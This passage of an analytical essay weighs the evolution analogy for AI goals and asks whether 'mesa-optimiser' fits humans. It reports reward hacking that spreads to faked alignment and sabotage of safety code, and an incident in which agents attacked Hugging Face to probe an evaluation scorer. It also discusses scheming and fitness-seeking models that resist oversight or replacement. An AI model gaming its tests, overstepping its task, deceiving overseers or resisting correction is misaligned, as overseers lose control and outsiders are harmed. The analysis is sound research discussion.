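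Mowshowitz is therefore right that the human case is evidence in principle, but it may still be close to worthless, as Pope argues. How strong the evidence is depends on how surprising a steady history would have been, and Kulveit's objection is a reason to be less certain about that than Pope is.

Mowshowitz also asked why Pope's point about fresh brains should comfort anyone. If human goals depend on the details of how and where each brain learns, AI goals presumably depend on similar details, and developers keep changing those. Pope was baffled, since he couldn't see where else a system's goals would come from. But Mowshowitz has a point, because discounting the human case as evidence of failure doesn't provide any evidence that AI training will succeed.

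### The reward system as a closer comparison

Pope proposes comparing AI training to learning within a single human life instead of to evolution. The brain's reward system, which makes some experiences pleasant and others painful, corresponds to the training signal, and what the person comes to value corresponds to the AI's goals. Selection influenced those values only by shaping the reward system and the way brains learn. He argues that once we know these and the person's surroundings, knowing about evolution adds nothing to an explanation of the person's values.

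This comparison also offers much more data. The human species evolved once, but billions of people have grown up with slightly different reward systems and very different experiences. In one discussion, Pope weighted his evidence about how training relates to goals at about 66 per cent for human learning, about 4 per cent for evolution and about 30 per cent for everything else, including experiments on AI.

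If the analogy holds, an AI will come to value things connected with what its developers rewarded, but not the reward itself. Someone who grew up happily with dogs usually wants dogs to exist and be well, and would be very unlikely to wipe them out even if they became enormously powerful. They would also probably refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed everyone else. So people are misaligned with their reward systems too, but in ways we can partly predict and mostly approve of.

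In the same discussion, a critic objected that the comparison takes the reward system for granted. Natural selection had to produce reward circuits that lead to compassion, and developers would have to produce something equivalent for AI. Pope replied that people blind from birth still develop ordinary human values, even though they lack every visual reward and much of the brain area that normally handles vision is used for other tasks. This suggests that small errors in a reward system needn't ruin the result. However, blind people share nearly all their other inborn rewards with everyone else, whereas the critic was worried about an AI that might share none of them.

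Another participant gave the example of a gay man who grows up where people punish him for being openly gay. He may learn to present himself as straight until he can leave, so the punishment changes his behaviour but not his desires. Nobody should wish it had changed his desires, but developers who punish a model for revealing unwanted aims might similarly teach it only to hide those aims.

The analogies with evolution and with the reward system both imply some difference between what training rewards and what the learner ends up wanting, but they differ on how large and how predictable it will be. The reward system seems the better analogy for models that learn under continual feedback because, unlike selection, feedback during a lifetime can respond to particular actions.

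The evolutionary comparison becomes more relevant when feedback is rare or comes long after the learner has acted.

### Byrnes's absent designer

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that would learn the way brains do, offered a different story in a January 2025 review of the debate. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* retells it, an intelligent designer called Ev replaces evolution. Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions, leaves and returns after 100,000 years.

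Suppose a designer, Ev, wanted people to have many descendants, so gave them hunger, lust and a fondness for babies. If Ev watched for a few generations, the design would seem to work. Some 4,000 generations later, Ev would find contraception, soft drinks and monasteries. Pope's complaint that evolution is a clumsy process doesn't apply here, because Ev can be as clever as any engineer. The design failed because people kept learning and inventing with nobody there to correct them.

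Byrnes therefore limits the worry to AI that learns in an open-ended way without supervision. When Pope's essay first appeared, Byrnes had commented that language models couldn't learn autonomously the way humans and AlphaZero can. AlphaZero is a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself.

Pope replied that a system can teach itself only in subjects where it is better at judging answers than at producing them. There it can generate many answers, train on the best and repeat. This works very well in chess, because the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where software can check a proof. It soon stops working where there is no reliable check, as with rival scientific theories or military plans. If he is right, open-ended learning will arrive in some subjects long before others.

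*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" for the room a learner has between corrections. Humans had an enormous amount under evolution, because the feedback on a lifetime of learning was little more than the number of offspring. A chatbot whose every answer gets a rating has very little. One reader pointed out that agreement about slack wouldn't end the dispute, because Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that developers would make good use of the chance to correct an AI.

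### How far AI systems had moved by 2026

Recent models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers may reward only the final result. One LessWrong reader asked Pope's supporters whether this now meets his conditions. If a model writes 50,000 words and receives a single mark for the answer, training does constrain its reasoning less than if each sentence were rated. But developers can read the reasoning and train on it, whereas natural selection has no access to an animal's thoughts. This advantage would shrink if models came to reason in a form that people can't read. The model also keeps what it learned from human writing when it starts a new problem.

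A reader of *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* imagined a further step in which many copies of an AI first learn separately and are later allowed to exchange notes. This would resemble the arrival of culture, because each copy could use what the others had worked out. But sharing notes alone wouldn't change the copies' weights, so developers could still decide whether any of it went into the next model.

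Models that reason at length between rewards come closer to Byrnes's condition than a chatbot that is rated on every answer. They still don't meet it, because developers decide what goes into each new model, whereas Ev was away for thousands of generations.

### Garfinkel's question

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, asked whether the human case adds anything to the general reasons for concern. He imagined that selection had instead produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. By analogy, training might produce AI systems that cared only about preserving their weights, and such systems would have an obvious reason to resist correction. If that finding would have been more alarming, it seems backwards to treat the opposite finding as alarming too. Garfinkel said this argument felt a little sophistical and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

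Whether training an AI resembles evolution depends on how we match the two cases. Natural selection preserves gene copies, and their number is also the measure of success. In AI training, gradient descent continually overwrites the weights, and success is measured by a score. A person who cared only about fitness might therefore correspond to an AI that cared only about its score. Whether that would be good depends on how well the score captures what the developers want. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about natural selection and advanced AI, notes that one natural explanation for power-hungry aliens is that they would have evolved by natural selection. An AI's weights have no such history of competing to be copied.

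Garfinkel's other example is violence. Killing at random would often have got our ancestors killed or driven out, and most people today are very reluctant to murder anyone. He finds this moderately reassuring for developers who reward AI systems for avoiding violence, and gives the result a B minus. People overcome this reluctance when the incentives are strong enough, a few people feel it only weakly, and it seems to fade when the method is unfamiliar, such as a drone strike rather than a blow with a rock. But our ancestors sometimes gained by killing, so selection never consistently rewarded restraint.

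The respondent who gave him the best answer started with a more abstract argument. Training requires certain behaviour in certain situations, and many different goals would produce that behaviour. Which goal a system ends up with, and how it behaves elsewhere, depends on what is easiest to learn. Anyone who accepts this already has the main reason for concern, and the respondent thought that human evolution then adds hardly any evidence. Humans are still a useful counterexample to the belief that the simplest goal will always be the intended one.

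That seems a fair estimate of its value. The abstract point doesn't show how often a system's goals differ from what it was trained to do, and a single species that arose through a very different process is weak evidence about it. Garfinkel's respondent suggested studying the question in language models instead. Researchers know far more about those models' training data than about our ancestors' lives, and they can change the training and see what happens.

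## What the human case implies for the idea of a mesa-optimiser

Researchers used to call optimisers that arise inside other optimisers "optimization daemons". According to Hubinger and colleagues, that term came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the systems sound too human, so they proposed "mesa-optimiser" instead. Their definition mentions neither humans nor evolution, although they use both as an illustration. Whether people satisfy the definition is therefore an open question, and the answer affects how much we can learn about AI from the term.

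### Testing the definition on people

Under this definition, an optimiser searches internally through options and scores them against an explicitly represented objective. Good results alone do not show that a system does this. A network that labels photographs correctly is not usually an optimiser, because the search happened during training and the network only applies the result. TreeQN, a program that looks ahead through a tree of possible future states before it acts, is an optimiser because its designers built the search in.

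People pass the first part of the test some of the time. A traveller who has to be at the airport by nine imagines the traffic, compares the train with a taxi and picks one. The same traveller flinches at a loud noise and greets a neighbour without comparing anything.

The second part is harder. In the morning the traveller wants to arrive by nine without spending too much, and can state that criterion. By the evening the traveller has dropped it and is looking for somewhere to eat. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as whatever criterion the system uses to select between possible outputs, so on a literal reading the traveller has one mesa-objective in the morning and another in the evening. But the argument about AI depends on an objective that lasts, because knowing an objective that changed with every task would not help anyone predict what the system will do in a new situation.

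Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives reasons to doubt that people have a single lasting objective. He uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for the inner mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Organisms have many such selectors, arranged in hierarchies. Heylighen also draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables, such as body temperature, within limits rather than maximising one of them.

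Human values are also hard to combine. Heylighen points out that someone who listed 24 criteria for buying a product would still have to decide how much each one mattered, and the criteria might not simply add up. Most of the values people rely on are never listed, because people aren't aware of using them.

He also claims that nobody could compute a complete utility function for the real world, because there are too many possible outcomes. This rules out perfect maximisers, but not creatures with one goal and limited means. A chess program, for example, has winning as its only goal, even though there are far more possible games than any computer could examine.

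The way people's priorities vary with context is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a woman can have a good meal alone (3 points for food, 0 for company) or a poor one with friends (1 for food, 2 for company). When she is hungry, food counts triple, so eating alone scores 9 and eating with friends scores 5. When she is lonely, company counts triple, and the scores are 3 and 7. Her weights have changed, but someone could say that she has had one objective all along, which includes hunger and loneliness as variables. An observer can fit an objective to any set of choices this way, much as one can say that a bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap.

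The claim becomes testable if it covers plans as well as choices. A woman with one objective that already took her hunger into account would know at breakfast what she was going to want at lunch, and would order it. If she orders a salad although she knows she will be hungry, pays to swap it for a burger at one o'clock and regrets the burger by three, a single stable ranking is a poor explanation. Her behaviour looks much more like the result of several drives that are strongest at different times. Such reversals are common enough that people buy apps to block their access to other apps.

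Reflection is also a problem for calling humans mesa-optimisers, because it can change their aims. Someone who donates a kidney to a stranger after thinking about fairness did not have that aim as a child, and may not have had it a year earlier. An observer could infer that the donor had a deeper objective all along and only discovered what it implied, but the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an objective that the brain represents.

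People run many short searches, each with a criterion they could state, but there is little evidence of one stored objective behind them all. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" for the whole network that carries out the search, and they warn against reading it as an agent inside that network. It therefore doesn't help to call a separate planner within the brain the mesa-optimiser.

It is also unclear which process should count as the base optimiser for people. If it is the brain's reward system, natural selection looks more like what Hubinger and colleagues call a meta-optimiser, whose task is to produce good optimisers. Calling people "misaligned mesa-optimisers" could therefore refer to the gap between their values and their lifetime reward or the gap between their values and their fitness. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, a contribution to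 the online debate, separates the two. Its author expects the AI counterpart of the second gap, between what a system values and what its creators wanted, to be much smaller than the human one.

### Three descriptions of human motives

If the strict definition fits people badly, the alternative closest to the 2019 definition is that people have one very abstract objective. *Broad picture of human values*, an Alignment Forum essay, describes a version in which everyone shares a utility function that has something to do with "flourishing" and stays the same across lifetimes and cultures, however much people's behaviour and stated preferences change. The essay then tries to reconcile this with a rival view called shard theory.

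Shard theory comes from Quintin Pope, whose objections to the evolution analogy appeared in the previous section, and Alex Turner, who questioned Soares's three offers. The podcast AXRP (2023) describes it as looking for what AI training has in common with learning during a human life. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, explains it with an example about friendship. Someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, such as the decision to see the friend and the idea of telling the joke. After many such evenings, the person has a shard, which is an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. On this account, a value is a collection of these influences, and a person can value friendship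 without representing it as a quantity to be maximised.

In the critique *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research on how people learn. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make values less tied to particular contexts. For instance, someone who reads that a favourite restaurant poisoned twenty customers can immediately stop wanting to eat there in any context, without having had a bad meal there.

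The third description centres on top-down influences. People plan, but other people supply and revise many of their goals. Earlier examples include Brazilian viewers of novelas, pupils who admire a childless teacher, and an heir who cares more about a surname than about descendants. On this view, the planner may work in much the same way everywhere, while its objective depends on whom it learns from.

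These descriptions lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a couple in a farming village want four children, then move to a city where homes are expensive, hardly any of their friends have babies and everyone thinks two children is plenty. All three descriptions allow for a smaller family in the city, but they differ on what would make it larger again.

| | One fixed objective | Context-dependent drives | A planner whose objective culture rewrites |
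|---|---|---|---|
| Why the couple want fewer children | each child now costs more of the other things that make life go well | they rarely meet the cues that used to arouse the wish | they have come to think that two is the right number |
| If homes become cheap | they soon want more | little change | little change |
| If they often look after a friend's baby | little change | the wish revives | little change, unless the friend also changes their minds |
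| If they return to the village | they want four again as soon as costs fall | the wish returns as the cues do | they go on wanting two until their neighbours persuade them otherwise |

The evidence in earlier sections favours a mixture of these descriptions. Births in Brazil fell after the Globo signal arrived, and a signal does not make housing more expensive. That fits the cultural description best, although a defender of the fixed objective could say that viewers had learned how pleasant life with a small family can be. People's feelings towards adopted siblings fit the second description, since years of living together predicted disgust regardless of what people believed about shared genes. Explaining the traveller's trip to the airport requires a planner.

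A system of this mixed kind can still thwart its developers' intentions, but in a different way from a system with one fixed objective. Developers should expect an AI with a fixed wrong objective to pursue it competently everywhere. An AI with drives that depend on context may behave well in nearly every familiar setting and oddly in a few new ones. If an AI's objective can be rewritten, developers can learn little from tests at the end of training about what that objective will be after a year of conversations and shared notes.

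### Planning inside trained networks

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early experiment on AI goals, which resembled the maze with red doors. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

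This showed that a system can keep its skills in a new setting and use them for the wrong thing. It didn't show mesa-optimisation in the strict sense, because the program would have scored the same whether it searched for ways to reach the end of the level or had learned a large set of reactions that amounted to "keep going right and don't die". Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

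Researchers must look inside a network to learn which kind of program it is. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had built a planning procedure into the network, but the researchers could read from its internal activity where it would walk and which way it would push each box, many moves ahead. When they altered that activity to represent a different route, the network tended to follow it. The network also revised its plans during its computation.

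Language models also plan, at least briefly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, it had internal activity that represented possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme. It was choosing the earlier words in the line to reach an ending it had already picked.

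These results mostly meet the first part of the definition. In both studies, changing the plan changed the behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. But finding a plan does not reveal the objective a network uses to evaluate plans. The model's aim of ending on a rhyme lasts for one line of verse, so it is short-lived, like the traveller's wish to be at the airport by nine. Neither study suggests that a language model has a single purpose that persists beyond the task.

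### Models that game their rewards

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes automatic tests. A model can sometimes make the tests report success without solving the problem, for example by ending the test program early. AI researchers call this reward hacking. At first sight, a model that does this has learned to pursue the test score.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same time began to do other things that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to be better aligned than it was and sometimes sabotaged code meant for safety research.

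The researchers then repeated the training, this time telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Neither a narrow proxy nor a desire for reward explains this well. A model that had only learned to end tests early would have no reason to sabotage anything. A model that wanted the highest score would have had the same incentives in both versions, because the same answers earned points in each. The instruction changed what cheating implied about the cheater. A person who cheats in an exam is probably less honest in other ways, but bluffing at poker is not a sign of dishonesty, because the game allows it.

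Anthropic's *Persona selection model* offers an explanation along these lines. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to imitate many sorts of people, real and fictional. Anthropic therefore compares the model to an author or actor, and the assistant users meet to one of its characters. Later training would mostly select and adjust the character. If that training rewards cheating, the most plausible character may be one who is dishonest in general. Under this model, asking what the network wants may get no better answer than asking what an actor wants while playing Macbeth. The character can still do damage if it has access to real computers.

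A much larger case arose outside any planned experiment in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for some way to pass.

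This resembles pursuit of the score itself more closely than anything in CoinRun. The agents reasoned about the scorer and cared about it enough to go far beyond their assignment. But some took part in experiments that might make them fail their own task, so that others would learn something. An agent that wanted only its own high score would not normally do that. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, in which case they had little to lose, and others may have been drawn into a shared project much as people are. Wijk and colleagues had access to over a thousand records of the agents' reasoning, but had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

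Heylighen argues that systems of this kind have no goals of their own, because their goals come from users' prompts. He also thinks they lack the drive to survive that evolution gave animals. The incident fits the first claim reasonably well, since the agents' concern with passing started with a task that people had set. But it also makes that claim less reassuring, because a goal that came from people was enough for hundreds of agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with the task.

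### If selection had run much longer

People give the scoring process far less attention than those agents did. Few have any interest in how selection "scores" them. One reason may be that selection has had little time to act on minds that know about it. In a footnote to a long report, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks readers to imagine that human technology stays at its present level while natural selection continues for a vastly longer time. He offers three possibilities for the people, or descendants of people, who would come to dominate:

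- They value inclusive fitness itself, or something like having selection favour their genes.
- They value something very closely correlated with fitness, such as having as many children as possible, and never think about fitness even as a means.
- They have other long-term goals, and pursue fitness because it will give those goals more power later.

A religious movement could produce people of the third kind. Its members might each have eight children because they want their faith to prevail, and they would lose interest in large families if they found a quicker way to spread it.

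Selection favours one of these people over another only if they leave different numbers of descendants. In the earlier example, where each extra birth lowered every child's chance of survival, a woman who wanted as many births as possible might have eight and raise 1.6 children on average, while one who valued fitness would stop at five and raise 2.5. Over time, selection would replace the first woman's desire with either a wish for fitness or a better proxy, such as a wish for many grown-up children. Once all three types raised the same number of children, selection would no longer favour any of them.

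The groups would behave differently again if offered something new, such as the imaginary treatment that gives a child perfect health by replacing all its DNA. Those who valued gene copies would refuse it, those who wanted children would probably accept it, and the believers would accept it if the child could still be brought up in the faith. If the believers later gained control of the world's governments and schools, they might stop having large families.

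Carlsmith suggests refining the question to ask which of the three would require the smallest change to existing human values, or the change easiest for evolution to make. The close correlate seems the best candidate, because many people already long for babies and selection could strengthen that longing without adding a new concept. Valuing fitness itself would require a firm link between an abstract idea and motivation. The third type needs no new desire, since people already have causes they care about, but they would have to accept a chain of reasoning throughout their lives and pass it on reliably to the next generation.

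That reliability is a serious difficulty, because if people have large families for the sake of a cause, selection works the same way whatever the cause is. The grandchildren of believers could have eight children each for the glory of a nation instead, with the same effect on their genes. Carlsmith discusses this problem for AI and credits it to Katja Grace. Once a system performs well in training only as a means to something else, its ultimate goal no longer affects its performance, and so may drift. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine continually adjusts his brain to make him stack better. He might come out obsessed with bricks, or with quite different views about charity.

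He calls the evolutionary version a loose analogy because culture and lifetime learning also play a role, and nothing in human evolution clearly corresponds to an AI's chance to escape its developers' control. His estimate for AI doesn't depend on the analogy. If a fairly advanced, goal-directed system that understands its situation were trained by the standard methods of the time, he thinks there is about a 25 per cent chance that it would perform well in substantial part to gain power later for itself or other AIs.

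### Which motives training selects

Alex Mallen, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has turned a similar set of possibilities into a general method. His "behavioral selection model", which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* restates, asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause those same patterns to survive training. To answer, he draws a diagram of causes and effects. For a coding model, a simplified chain might run:

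working code → passed tests → reward → the pattern survives training → the pattern influences the deployed model → power over the long term

He then sorts motives by where their goals fall on the chain. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it, such as reward. Schemers want something that comes after that influence, and treat doing well in training as a means to get it. Kludges are bundles of proxies from earlier in the chain that each happened to work in training, such as writing special code for particular tests or telling users what they like to hear.

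| Mallen's term | Nearest of Carlsmith's outcomes | What it does in a training task | What it might do when it has more freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | people who value fitness itself | whatever earns selection | take control of the scoring, or make itself hard to replace |
| Kludge | people who value close correlates | whatever earns selection | repeat old tricks, with mixed results |
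| Schemer | people who use fitness as a means | whatever earns selection | pursue its real aim, and resist oversight |

The third column is the same in every row because Mallen is describing idealised versions that are all perfectly fitted to training, so their behaviour in training can't distinguish them. He thinks developers make the mistake of recording reward hacking without asking about the motive. If a system cheats because it wants reward, it may find new ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while one that cheats out of habit probably won't carry out an ambitious plan it has never practised.

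Predicting which family will appear requires some other consideration, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests simplicity. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have one goal that applies everywhere, and training may strengthen a widely useful pattern more often than a narrow one. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether good behaviour is still its best strategy. If it always is during training, the mechanism for checking has no use and may fade, leaving the fitness-seeker.

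A general goal may not replace most of the specific knowledge, which would weaken the argument. A student who wants high marks still has to learn French, chemistry and history, and the wish is a tiny part of what they need to pass the exams. If most of a model's skill similarly consists of particular methods, a kludge might be hardly more complicated than a reward-seeker. Natural selection seems to have produced something close to a kludge in humans, though it was working on brains that had no way to learn about genes.

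"The score" is also less definite than it sounds. In the usual methods of reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to its return, which adds up the rewards that follow it and gives less weight to later ones:

*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*rₜ₊₁* + γ²*rₜ₊₂* + …

Here *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number below 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a model can take 5 points now or 6 points two steps later. The second option has a return of 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. A model that optimised for total reward over the whole task would wait for the 6 points, and one that optimised for the return of its present action would take the 5. The two behave identically if the only reward comes at the end, which Redwood Research describes as standard practice for language models. So training may not determine which score a model optimises for, just as human ancestry did not determine whether "fitness" means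 copies of DNA or copies of the information in it.

A third kind of fitness-seeker aims to stay in use, and it worries Redwood the most of the three. Developers can probably catch a simple reward-seeker early, for instance by honestly offering it control of its own reward in an isolated test and seeing whether it accepts. If they then train that behaviour away, they may be left with a model that would pass the test because it sacrifices a little reward now to stay in use.

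Redwood reports signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models but considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will become the norm, partly because of inoculation prompting. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* compares models that care about reward only within the current task with models that also care about it afterwards. It argues that the first kind is more likely, since reinforcement learning favours it, but that the answer isn't obvious. These are reasoned guesses, and no experiment has yet measured how often each motive arises.

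Strategic behaviour doesn't by itself show that an AI is seeking reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post about how reward-seeking might emerge, imagines an AI trained to promote dumbbells that learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached, perhaps because its training pictures always showed someone lifting them. The AI might hide this preference simply because hiding it leads to more dumbbells with arms, in which case it would be deceiving its developers to pursue a proxy rather than reward.

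Mallen thinks his model's biggest omission is what happens after selection. Reflection might be the main cause of AI motives, and he expects culture to matter too, once AI systems can stay coherent long enough to have one. He bases this on the human case, where cultural evolution explains a huge amount of what people want. These processes would be faster in AI systems that had lasting memory, communication between copies or control over their own learning. An AI that could influence its own training would be a little like parents who edit embryos, because in both cases preferences alter the material that selection works on.

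His point fits the third description of human motives, and it implies a limit on what any theory of training can predict. A biologist who perfectly understood the selection pressures on early humans could have predicted a taste for sugar, and probably a concern for reputation, but not monasteries.

### Whether the term still helps

The best reason to keep the term "mesa-optimiser" is that it separates what a process selects for from what its product pursues. Before 2019, people could easily assume that a program trained to reach doors must have reaching doors as its goal. The term also gives researchers something to look for inside a network, and the Sokoban study shows that looking for it can succeed. If a system meets the definition, its choices after training depend on its mesa-objective and no longer on the base objective, so in unfamiliar conditions it should keep pursuing the mesa-objective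 even where the two conflict.

The term also has drawbacks. It encourages people to look for one objective per system, whereas humans seem to have many, and language models may have a different set for each character they play. It also suggests that a network becomes dangerous when it starts to search, but a large kludge with no search could do serious harm, and Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Much of the later work doesn't need the strict definition. Carlsmith assumes only that the AIs he discusses are well understood as using a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and Mallen's three families don't require an objective stored in any particular form.

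The term "mesa-optimiser" now does more harm than good when applied to humans. The weak conclusion from the evolution analogy requires only that selection favoured one thing and that people pursue others, which is true however many objectives they have. Calling a couple who choose to have one child mesa-optimisers adds the claim that their brains contain a fixed goal, which the evidence does not support, and makes their decision sound like a malfunction.

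In AI, the term "mesa-optimiser" is worth keeping, but only for systems in which researchers have found both the search and the objective. On present evidence, neither the CoinRun program nor the agents that attacked Hugging Face qualify. People can still say that those agents planned, reasoned about the scorer and acted as if passing mattered a great deal to them. A record of the agents' reasoning can't establish whether their weights contain a lasting objective, and the investigators did not claim that it could.
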